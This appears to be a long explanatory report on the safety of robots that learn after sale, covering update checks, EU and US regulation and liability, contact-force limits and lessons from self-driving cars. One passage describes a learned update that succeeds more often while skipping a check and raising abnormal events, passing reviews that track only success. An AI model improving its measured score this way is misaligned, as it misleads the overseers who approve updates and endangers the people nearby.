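|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Installed updates that led to unsafe behaviour | 0% | 60% | 0% |
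| Attempts that broke or nearly broke a safety rule | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The staged checks kept out the unsafe updates but also lost most of the average improvement. With the checks, the robot gained 1.9 points over never updating, compared with 7.4 points when it accepted every update. This difference in success between the two update methods could be due to chance. Even if it is real, a smaller improvement would be a reasonable tradeoff for a robot that works near people.

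Engineers should compare each new version of the software with an older, thoroughly tested version as well as with the one before it, because small problems can add up across updates. One planted fault raised the rate of abnormal events by four percentage points and passed the first screening because the threshold was five. Later checks caught it. But if engineers compare each version only with the one before, five such updates in a row could each pass and together add 20 points.

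After the silent run, the developer can release the update to a few robots. Ten café robots would together have a hand nearby about ten times a day. If one in 50 of those encounters led to contact, it would take about 15 days to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A log of the arm's speed near hands would show the fault on the first day, before it hurt anyone. A developer who tracked only how often and how quickly the robots completed their tasks could approve the update. Qin and colleagues give the example of a new version that grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check. It succeeds more often and each movement stays within the force limit, but abnormal events rise from 5% to 18%.

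If a fault appears, the developer can roll the robots back to the previous version. In Qin and colleagues' tests, about 80% of rollbacks restored safe operation. Rollback may be harder on a real robot, since a simulator can reset the scene instantly. A café robot holding a cup over someone's arm should reach a safe state before it changes software. Engineers should also remove the bad version's recordings from the training data, or check their labels, so that the next version doesn't learn the same fault. Rollback is easier when the update is a small add-on, like the second policy in *Q-OIL*. Nguyen and colleagues found that recent systems increasingly keep their changes in separate parts like this.

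Neither Kim nor Qin and colleagues tested their checks on real robots. Qin and colleagues used a single robot, so they did not test releasing an update to only part of a fleet. Wang and colleagues updated real robots during their work, but did not measure whether any check would stop an unsafe version. The evidence for these safeguards is therefore weaker than the evidence that updates improve performance.

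### What European law requires before and after a sale

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, sets rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Before selling such a machine, the manufacturer must assess the hazards that could foreseeably arise as it learns, as well as those present from the start. In use, the machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The regulation also prohibits changes to the machine's settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes during a learning phase.

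The effect on the café robot would depend on which part protects people's hands. If the manufacturer relies on the learned policy to slow the arm, the policy performs a safety function. The European Parliament lists safety components that use machine learning in this way among six categories that need assessment by an independent body. If a separate, fixed controller limits the speed, the manufacturer can retrain the policy without changing the safety function. The regulation therefore gives manufacturers a reason to keep critical limits outside the policy.

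The regulation treats some changes as "substantial modifications", and whoever makes one professionally takes on the manufacturer's duties for the parts it affects. A change counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and if it creates or increases a danger in a way that calls for new protective devices or structural measures. A manufacturer that always planned to make its robot faster could therefore argue that the café update doesn't qualify, but the ban on hazardous changes to the robot's rules could still apply.

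Home robots may fall outside these rules altogether. The regulation excludes household appliances covered by EU law on electrical or radio equipment, and it is unclear whether a court would consider a humanoid that does chores to be an appliance. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation can fill some of the gaps for consumer products. It lists a product's ability to learn among the factors in judging whether the product is safe.

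The EU's AI Act has two further rules for systems that keep learning. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems to control feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The café robot has such a loop, because its fast movements become the examples for its next version. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the developer specified in the first assessment. A developer could therefore get approval for a defined range of learning instead of a single fixed version.

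A 2026 amendment changed how these rules affect robots. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date it entered into force. The amendment moved machinery to a part of the EU's AI Act where most of the Act's duties don't apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk organisation, concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

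The Commission must carry over the requirements of Article 15, among others, but not those of Article 43, so machinery will probably keep its own, narrower test of when an update needs a new assessment. Until the added requirements apply, manufacturers will have to follow the Machinery Regulation's rules on learning but not the AI Act's.

For high-risk AI in other regulated products, such as some radio equipment, the AI Act's duties apply directly from 2 August 2028. A model already on the market by then can stay on sale under the earlier rules until its design changes significantly. If a robot receives a new policy every month, regulators will have to decide how much retraining counts as a significant design change.

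### Approving changes in advance

The United States has no general approval process for robots that learn after sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission does not approve most products before they are sold, but it can seek recalls, and companies must quickly report defects that could create a substantial hazard. Employers have a general duty to protect staff from recognised serious hazards. These rules can apply to a dangerous update after its release, but they don't require an outside body to check it first.

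Medical devices are an exception. In December 2022, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the approved method. It generally has to apply again for a significant change outside the plan. The FDA's December 2024 guidance divides the plan into three parts, which the table adapts to the café robot.

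| Part of the plan | What it covers | Café robot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes the manufacturer expects to make | Handle new cup shapes and place cups faster, with no change to the arm's speed near hands |
| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change | Run 1,000 paired tests with and without a hand, then release to ten robots first |
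| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls those risks | Weigh faster service against harder contacts, and explain how the tests would reveal them |

This model suits robots because it lets a manufacturer keep changing its software, with review. It also makes the manufacturer specify which behaviour must stay the same, providing the list of protected skills that Nguyen and colleagues found missing.

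This kind of plan works best for a narrow job. An FDA plan has to keep the device within its intended use, such as finding signs of a particular disease in a scan, where the manufacturer can measure errors against known answers. Placing cups is similarly specific. If a home robot could learn any chore its owner requested, the manufacturer could hardly describe the changes in advance, let alone the tests, and would have to ask for approval one group of tasks at a time. A plan would also be hard to follow for a fleet that receives new versions every few minutes.

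### Who pays when an update hurts someone

Nguyen and colleagues consider it unclear whether the manufacturer, the operator or the learning process should be responsible for harm caused by a robot's learned behaviour. A learning process can't pay compensation, so in practice the responsible party has to be a person or a company. A new EU law settles much of this question within the EU.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The claimant must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, though courts can presume one or both in some cases, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The injured person doesn't have to be the buyer, so a café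 customer or a visiting child could claim.

Under the previous directive, from 1985, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. The new directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control. It also requires courts to consider how a product's ability to learn affects its safety. If the café robot injured a barista after the update, the manufacturer could be liable even if the robot was safe when it was sold.

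A robot sold in November 2026 will normally stay under the old law, even if a harmful update arrives in 2027. Two people injured by the same update on the same day could therefore have different rights if one robot was sold a few weeks before the other. A substantially modified robot may count as a new product, and the new directive could then apply.

The manufacturer is not responsible for everything that goes wrong. The table shows who would probably be liable for an injury in the EU under the new directive and national law.

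| What went wrong | Who probably answers |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer's update stopped the arm slowing near hands | The manufacturer |
| The café covered a sensor or used the robot outside its operating limits | The café, perhaps with the manufacturer if it should have expected the misuse |
| Another company retrained the robot without the manufacturer's consent | That company, if it made a substantial modification and then supplied the robot |
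| The owner ignored a safety update | The owner, if a court finds negligence, because installing the update was outside the manufacturer's control |

Claims against a careless café or owner depend mainly on each country's law, since the European Commission withdrew its proposal for separate AI liability rules in 2025. A developer that installs updates automatically does not have to rely on owners to install them, but it also keeps control of the software and therefore keeps the liability.

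In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law. Manufacturers can usually be liable for a defective product even if they were not careless, but traditionally only if the defect existed when the product was sold. Someone hurt after an update could argue that the update itself was defective, or that the manufacturer was negligent to release it. Courts have had little opportunity to decide how these arguments apply to robots that learn.

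In either system, the injured person may need to find out which version the robot was running and why it moved as it did. The Machinery Regulation requires logs of safety software versions to be kept for five years, but records of a learning safety system's decisions for only one. It requires both solely so that manufacturers can show the authorities that they comply. Under the new liability directive, an injured person generally has three years to begin a claim after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, so the decision records could be gone before the claim begins.

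The directive gives manufacturers a reason to keep these records longer. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so. The manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption, but without the records it will struggle to show that the arm slowed down before it reached the barista's hand.

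## What makes one setting riskier than another?

The risk depends on the setting as well as the software. A robot arm that no longer slows down near hands is a danger to the baristas in a café, but the same fault would do little harm in a fenced-off part of a warehouse, where nobody is within reach.

### How engineers rate a danger

Engineers who assess machines usually start from ISO 12100, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. Under this standard, risk combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. The likelihood depends on how often people are exposed to the danger, how often something goes wrong, and whether people can get out of the way.

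A related standard, ISO 13849-1, turns this into three two-way choices that determine how reliable a safeguard has to be. The required reliability runs from level a, the least demanding, to level e. The table shows four of the eight combinations of choices, with invented examples.

| Possible injury | Exposure | Can the person avoid it? | Level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Frequent | Usually | b | A slow library robot bumps a librarian's ankle |
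| Serious | Rare | Usually | c | A technician enters the fenced area around a warehouse arm |
| Serious | Frequent | Usually | d | A cook works beside an arm that lifts baskets out of hot oil |
| Serious | Frequent | Hardly ever | e | A robot passes hot tea over someone lying in bed |

A level c safeguard may fail dangerously up to three times in a million hours, and a level e safeguard less than once in ten million hours. Learned policies are far less reliable than this. Suppose a robot does ten tasks an hour, fails at 1% of them, and endangers someone in one failure out of 1,000. It would endanger someone about once every 10,000 hours, which is 1,000 times the limit for level e.

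The method also works only if engineers can estimate how often something will go wrong. That is difficult when a robot's behaviour changes with each update, so it is safer to assume that mistakes will happen and concentrate on the other factors.

### Seven questions about a setting

For a robot that is still learning, those factors lead to some practical questions:

1. Who is present, and are they trained adults? A warehouse worker knows how far the arm can reach, but a four-year-old may try to hug it.
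2. Did they agree to be near a robot that is still learning? Customers and visitors usually had no say.
3. Can people and the robot be kept apart? A fence works even when the policy is wrong, and so does a schedule that has the robot work when the room is empty.
4. Is someone watching? A person in the room can move a child away or turn off a stove, which a remote operator can't do.
5. Are there heat, blades, water or stairs? These allow a weak, slow robot to cause a serious injury.
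6. Can a mistake be undone? Staff can pick up a dropped parcel, but they can't take back a wrong pill once someone has swallowed it.
7. What do the cameras see? Shelves of boxes are rarely private, while a bathroom almost always is.

A learning robot records the people around it and uses the recordings to improve later models. A drill press does neither, so ordinary machine assessment barely covers consent or cameras.

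A setting's risk can change during the day. A restaurant kitchen at four in the morning may be as empty as a fenced warehouse cell, so a developer can use those hours for the robot's early practice.

### How much energy does a robot carry?

The table compares a robot's energy when walking (half its mass times its speed squared) with its energy when falling (its mass times gravity times the height its centre of mass drops).

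| Event | Calculation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| A 30 kg robot walks at 1.4 m/s | ½ × 30 × 1.4² | 29 joules |
| The same robot falls, and its centre of mass drops 0.8 m | 30 × 9.81 × 0.8 | 235 joules |
| A 70 kg robot falls, and its centre of mass drops 0.9 m | 70 × 9.81 × 0.9 | 618 joules |

A fall therefore releases eight times as much energy as the smaller robot carries at an ordinary walking pace. Slowing the robot down hardly helps, because nearly all of this energy comes from its height. If the 30 kg robot topples like a rigid pole 1.6 metres tall, its head hits the floor at almost 7 metres per second. Someone underneath would absorb only part of the energy, but even a small part could injure them.

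Industrial arms that work near people move with much less energy. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot with learned skills in a working factory. In the zone where the robot slows down for people, its peak energy was 0.295 joules, about a hundredth of the walking robot's and below the strictest limit that applied, which was 0.49 joules for a hand.

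Falls are also a common way for humanoids to endanger people. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 126 recorded events between people and humanoids by type. The robot fell onto a person in 18, the largest category listed, and struck someone with its arm or torso in 15. Another 13 involved a movement based on a perception error. These counts don't show how often such events happen per hour of work.

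The method in *SafeFall* (2025) teaches robots to fall more gently, and it reduced the peak contact force by 68% in more than 5,000 test falls. But it is designed to protect the robot. One movement it learned was to rotate and stretch out an arm to absorb the impact, and that arm could hit a person standing next to the robot.

### How much contact can a person take?

The usual limits for contact with a robot come from ISO/TS 15066. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace them largely to a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when it began to hurt. Except on the head and face, ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice as much force for contact lasting less than half a second as for longer contact.

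Engineers convert a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring between two masses:

fastest speed = F ÷ √(k × m)

F is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m combines the mass of the robot with the mass of the body part that moves when hit: m = (robot mass × body part mass) ÷ (robot mass + body part mass).

For the chest, the force limit is 140 newtons, or 280 for a brief contact. The stiffness is 25,000 newtons per metre and the moving mass is 40 kg. If a 30 kg robot walks into someone, m is about 17.1 kg and the fastest speed within the brief-contact limit is 280 ÷ √(25,000 × 17.1), or 0.43 metres per second. The next table repeats the calculation with other values that *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces from the document.

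| Body part | Force limit for lasting contact | Energy limit for brief contact | Fastest speed for a 30 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 0.03 J (force not doubled) | 0.12 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 0.56 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 1.6 J | 0.43 m/s |
| Hand or finger | 140 N | 0.52 J | 1.3 m/s |

This calculation treats the robot as one solid block. Real robots have joints that yield on impact, and the ISO formula for robot arms counts only half of the moving mass, which would raise the chest limit to 0.54 metres per second. Either way, a robot that walks at 1.4 metres per second is well above the limit.

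The hand has the highest speed limit in the table because it is light and gets pushed out of the way. A hand trapped against a worktop can't move, so the lower limit for lasting contact applies. This reduces the speed limit to 0.09 metres per second, about a fourteenth of the figure in the table. A cluttered kitchen has many more places where a hand could get trapped than an open warehouse aisle does.

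The limits are also set for blunt surfaces. Pressing with 140 newtons on a square centimetre of skin may only hurt, but the same force on a knife edge touching one square millimetre would apply a hundred times the pressure. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that, as of December 2024, no ISO standard set force limits for sharp contact. A robot holding a knife could therefore stay within every force limit and still cut someone badly.

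### Why children and frail people are poorly covered

Exceeding a limit doesn't necessarily injure anyone, because pain starts well before injury. But everyone in the Mainz study was a healthy adult, so the margin between pain and injury is less certain for a toddler or someone with brittle bones.

Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a wheeled robot into crash-test dummies, including one the size of a three- to five-year-old child. The robot weighed 60 kg alone and 133 kg with a passenger. At a collision speed of 3.1 metres per second, which is possible when a person and a robot move towards each other, the robot had a 32% chance of seriously injuring the child's chest without a passenger and a 51% chance with one. With a passenger, the risk of a serious head injury was 14%.

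The tests showed no significant risk of serious injury to the child's head or chest at 1.5 metres per second or less. The researchers recommend staying below that speed, or covering robots in soft material. In their model, a rubber surface cut peak head acceleration by up to 82%. But the estimated chance of breaking an adult's shin was 15% at 1.5 metres per second and 8% at 1.0. Compared with younger men, the chance of a fracture was 1.68 times as high for men over 70 and 1.89 times as high for women over 70.

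The person may also fall over. When the dummies hit the concrete floor, the impact would have caused a serious head injury in seven of 14 trials with the child dummy and one of three with the adult dummy, regardless of the robot's speed. Dummies can't show how often a real person would keep their balance. A bump at walking pace might only make a healthy adult step back, but it could put a frail person in hospital.

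A child's height also matters, because a gripper that would brush an adult's hip may be level with a child's face, which has the lowest limit in the table.

### Where the safety standards stop

ISO standards give developers detailed safety requirements, but each standard covers only certain settings. The table gives the latest known status of each standard, and the status of the drafts is as of 2026.

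| Standard | What it covers | Where it stops | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Homes, healthcare and contact with the public | New edition published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | Industrial and medical uses | 2014 edition in force, revision awaiting approval |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Workplaces open to the public, and all other non-industrial settings | Committee draft |

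ISO 10218 is the most developed of the three. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition with the 2011 one. The new edition adds requirements on cybersecurity and on misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, and incorporates much of ISO/TS 15066, including the contact limits. It no longer treats any robot as inherently safe for working with people. Zanella and colleagues explain that only a particular use of a robot can be considered safe, because a gentle arm becomes dangerous when someone attaches a blade to it.

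Robots in hotels, restaurants and homes fall under ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers robots that fetch and carry things, robots that physically assist people, and robots that carry people. The revised version, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, reached the final approval stage in July 2025, but no reports of its publication had appeared by early December 2026.

Neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 fits a humanoid working in a factory well. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the first does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and the second does not apply to industrial sites. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to fill this gap for machines that could become unstable without power. It is meant only for workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a hotel lobby.

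Humanoid robots may also start working outside safety cages a few months before the safety standard for them is ready. Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* describes a three-year process that began in July 2025, so the standard should be ready around mid-2028. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected humanoids to start working outside cages within 18 months of October 2026, or by April 2028.

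China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), they recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, about half the pace of a strolling adult. That is close to the chest limit for a 30 kg robot. By the same calculation, a 70 kg robot would have to slow to 0.35 metres per second, so a single top speed for all humanoids protects people less from heavier ones.

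In December 2026, the Chinese government opened a consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards, including one on mechanical safety and one on ethics. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that the ethics standard would require automatic protection in private settings and limits on intimate physical contact. It lists homes, elder care, medical care and childcare among the settings where humanoids are quickly coming into close contact with people.

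### Warehouses as a baseline

Warehouses are a relatively safe setting. The people there are adults whom the employer can train, a fence can keep them away from the robot, and the layout rarely changes. Most mistakes damage only goods.

Rivière and Denain describe Amazon's Vulcan, for example, as a fixed arm that takes items such as books and bags of sweets from storage pods and stows them in compartments. It works in a zone without people and calls for help when it can't handle something. Such systems are already more than 99% reliable, and may be as much as 99.9% reliable. If one fails, the likely result is a crushed bag of sweets.

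Developers also have far more experience with warehouse robots than with humanoids. Companies bought about 117,500 professional robots for transport and logistics in 2025, compared with about 7,000 full-size humanoids, according to industry figures in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Standards for warehouse robots are more complete as well. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that the United States now has a standard covering the duties of companies that use mobile robots, in addition to its standards for those who build and install them.

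Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiran Ravindran compared injury records from Amazon warehouses with and without robots. The warehouses with robots had about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones. Robots that bring shelves to workers save them a lot of walking, but the workers may repeat the same movements at a faster pace. A fence can't prevent injuries from repetitive movement, and a developer who counts only collisions will miss them.

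Even in a warehouse, the risk also depends on what the robot is allowed to pick up, because some goods are dangerous. In December 2018, an automated machine at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital, according to local officials.

### Why care settings are so demanding

Hospitals and care homes have some of the same advantages as warehouses. Trained staff are on duty day and night, and floors are usually level and doors wide. The potential benefit is also larger than in most homes. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids carry meals, coffee and laundry, leaving staff more time to spend with residents.

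But the contact limits are often least accurate for the residents. Many are over 70, some can't get out of bed, and some have dementia and may grab the robot or forget it is there. Residents may not be able to understand or agree to the risk. The cameras may record people undressed or receiving treatment.

Small mistakes can also have serious consequences. If a resident asks for a warm bath and the robot runs the water at 60°C, it can cause a deep burn in about five seconds, and someone with poor feeling in their legs may not notice in time to pull away. Moving an object ten centimetres is usually harmless in a warehouse, but moving a bedside table that far might pull out a drip or put a walking frame out of reach.

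It can also be unclear which rules apply. A robot that delivers lunch in a care home is probably a service robot, but one that hands out medicine or helps treat a patient may count as a medical device. ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 both exclude medical uses, so the manufacturer would have to follow medical-device rules instead.

Even within one building, the risk depends heavily on the task. A robot that takes clean sheets along a staff corridor at night works in conditions close to those in a warehouse. If the same robot helps someone out of bed, a slip could break that person's hip. Developers who want robots to learn in care settings should start with deliveries away from residents, and treat any task that involves touching a resident as a new setting.

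### Six settings compared

The table scores each setting on the seven questions, from 1 for the least difficult to 3 for the most. The scores are rough judgements about a robot working during normal hours or, for roads, a self-driving car. Adding them up would be misleading, because a good score for privacy does not offset a risk of burns.

| Question | Warehouse | Hotel | Restaurant | Home | Hospital or care home | Road |
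|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are untrained or vulnerable people present? | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Are there people who have not agreed? | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Is it hard to keep people and robot apart? | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Is it hard for someone to watch and step in? | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Are there heat, blades, water, stairs or fast traffic? | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Are mistakes hard to undo? | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
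| Do the cameras see private things? | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Warehouses score 2 on agreement because staff may not feel free to refuse. Care settings rank among the most demanding because the same person may be easily injured, unable to move away and unable to agree to the risk.

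## What have self-driving cars shown about learning among the public?

Companies have been improving self-driving cars on public roads since 2009, which makes this the longest trial of machines that learn among the public. They have done so even though roads are about as demanding as care homes for a machine that is still learning. Traffic moves fast, nobody can undo a collision, and pedestrians never agreed to take part.

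### How Waymo expanded step by step

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project. At first, trained operators sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. When one did, engineers could later work out whether the car would otherwise have crashed. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) reports that the cars drove themselves for about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and were in 11 crashes, two of which injured someone.

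In 2013 Google let some employees use its self-driving cars on freeways, and filmed them. The employees were supposed to watch the road, but some napped, put on make-up or played with their phones at up to 56 miles per hour. Google stopped developing software that relied on a person to take over at short notice and aimed for a car that needed no driver.

| Date | Step | Who was in the car |
|---|---|---|
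| April 2017 | Selected Phoenix residents begin using the cars | Passengers and a test driver |
| Late 2017 | Cars drive around a Phoenix suburb with nobody in the driver's seat | Employees |
| December 2018 | A few hundred people in Phoenix can pay for rides | Passengers and, usually, a test driver |
| 2020 | Driverless rides open to the public in Phoenix | Passengers only |
| 2022 to 2024 | Service spreads to San Francisco, Los Angeles and, on a limited scale, Austin | Passengers only |
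| November 2025 | Public rides begin on freeways | Passengers only |

The public waited 11 years for a driverless ride, and another five for one on a freeway. Most steps in the rollout changed only one or two things, such as who was watching the car or where it could go. Waymo also tests each new version of its software against set criteria before releasing it. A car in a confusing scene can request information from a remote worker but still drives itself, so a slow video link is less dangerous than if the worker were steering.

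### Tesla's customers as supervisors

Tesla collects much of its data from customers. Its software steers and brakes their cars while they watch the road, and engineers learn where the software went wrong from the moments when customers take over. Tesla can gather data from far more roads than Waymo's fleet covers, and the customers pay for the cars.

Drivers who supervise an automated system can stop paying attention, as Google filmed in 2013. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising such systems is monotonous and that many drivers trust them too much. In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the United States because its Autopilot software might not do enough to keep drivers attentive.

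Even a huge amount of supervised driving reveals little about how safe the software would be without a driver, because the record leaves out crashes that an alert customer prevents. *It Can Think* argues that Tesla's customer data alone was not enough to produce a driverless taxi, and that the company had to run robotaxis in Austin with people on board to collect interventions. Waymo had used test drivers in the same way years earlier.

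### What went wrong

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 100 metres away. The car could have stopped in about 30 metres, but its software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

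Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to reduce false alarms, and switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency brake while its own software was driving. The remaining safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone. The Board gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's poor oversight of its operators. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

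A human supervisor is a safeguard only while paying attention. A developer who relies on one therefore has to monitor the supervisor as well as the machine, and keep an automatic brake that works when both fail.

In October 2023, a self-driving taxi owned by Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after a human driver hit her and threw her into its path. When Cruise staff met regulators, they did not mention the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to play the full video of the crash, but connection problems had often kept regulators from seeing the last part.

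California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The company later admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise could have corrected its software, but it had lost the trust of the people who decided whether it could operate. The case also shows why investigators need a machine's original recordings and cannot rely on the developer's account of them.

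Waymo's most serious recent problems came on freeways. In April 2026 its cars drove past signs and into closed construction zones in the Phoenix area six times, five of them on the same day. The Washington Times (2026) reported that on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled 3,871 cars. Its software either failed to recognise the construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

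Freeway rides resumed later in the year, but on 5 November three cars entered an active closure on Route 101. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, until an officer swerved in front of it. Potter reports these events in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), California's Department of Motor Vehicles concluded that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from freeways starting 11 November.

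Waymo then suspended freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, as it did in its first years.

Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the Route 101 incident, but a construction worker could easily have been standing behind those cones. After more than 200 million miles on city streets, the cars still could not handle freeway construction zones reliably. The mistakes also came in clusters, as expected when every car runs the same software, and the first round of corrections did not stop them. Developers of other robots should expect similar unforeseen mistakes when they move a reliable machine to a setting that looks only slightly different.

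### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Waymo's safety record on ordinary streets is very good. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo publishes these rates along with the underlying data.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers over the same distance |
|---|---|---|
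| Any injury | About 180 | About 1,020 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 88 | 169 |

These figures include every crash, whoever was at fault. The comparison group is all human drivers in the same areas, weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most. It includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the 82% doesn't show how the cars compare with a sober, alert driver. Waymo also raised the human crash rate to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. That adjustment is reasonable, but it relies on a national estimate that may not fit each city.

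The record leaves out freeways, where Waymo's recent problems have occurred, and covers cities with hardly any snow. Waymo acknowledges it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths. The record also combines all versions of Waymo's software, so a good average could hide a version that performed poorly.

An outside study supports the main result. IIHS examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found an injury crash rate 81% lower than that of human drivers. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the rate was 68% lower overall but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The researchers had to discard or reclassify most of the federal crash reports, some of which described events as minor as a car scraping its underside on a driveway. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because companies must report crashes but not miles, and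 only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage.

The pooled figures compare the cars with human drivers and don't directly show whether the cars became safer through use. An older example on Waymo's site allows a rough check. In the first 71.1 million miles, the cars were in 34 crashes in which an airbag went off, or 0.48 per million miles. The total by June 2026 was about 80, which leaves about 46 for the next 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million. The rate roughly halved, a larger drop than chance would easily explain. Some of the change may come from different cities, newer cars or revised counting rules. Even if all of it came from better software, the figures don't show how much engineers learned from public driving and how much from simulation.

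### How much can a clean record prove?

Serious injuries are rare, so a record without any may only mean that the trial was short. Suppose they happen at random, at an average rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). The highest rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster can rule out only a risk above about 3%.

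To show that its robots cause fewer than one serious injury per million hours, a developer would need 3 million hours of operation without a serious injury. A fleet of 1,000 robots working eight hours a day would take 375 days to reach that total. If one serious injury happened in that time, the developer would need about 4.7 million hours in total, or 593 days, to support the same claim.

The target is stricter than what human drivers achieve. Assuming an average speed of 25 miles per hour, the human drivers in Waymo's comparison are in about five serious-injury crashes per million hours. But few people would accept as much risk from a robot that folds towels as from a car that takes them where they need to go.

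The 375-day figure also holds only if the robots run the same software throughout. The next table shows how much evidence the fleet can gather about each version before a new one replaces it.

| A new version arrives every | Injury-free hours per version | Highest plausible rate per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Week | 56,000 | 54 |
| 30 days | 240,000 | 12.5 |
| 90 days | 720,000 | 4.2 |
| 375 days | 3,000,000 | 1 |

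If the developer updates the robots weekly, a week without serious injuries is still consistent with a rate of 54 per million hours. If a version that dangerous stayed in use for a year, the fleet would seriously injure about 160 people. To reach the target within a week, the developer would need almost 54,000 robots, and any fault would then endanger people near all of them.

A developer can instead count the hours from earlier versions, as Waymo does with miles. But this works only if the new version is no more dangerous than the old ones, and an update can easily introduce new dangers. The hours are more convincing if each update is small and the developer has tested the behaviours that protect people.

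### The problem of driving to safety

In a classic RAND study, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety, given that there were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2013.

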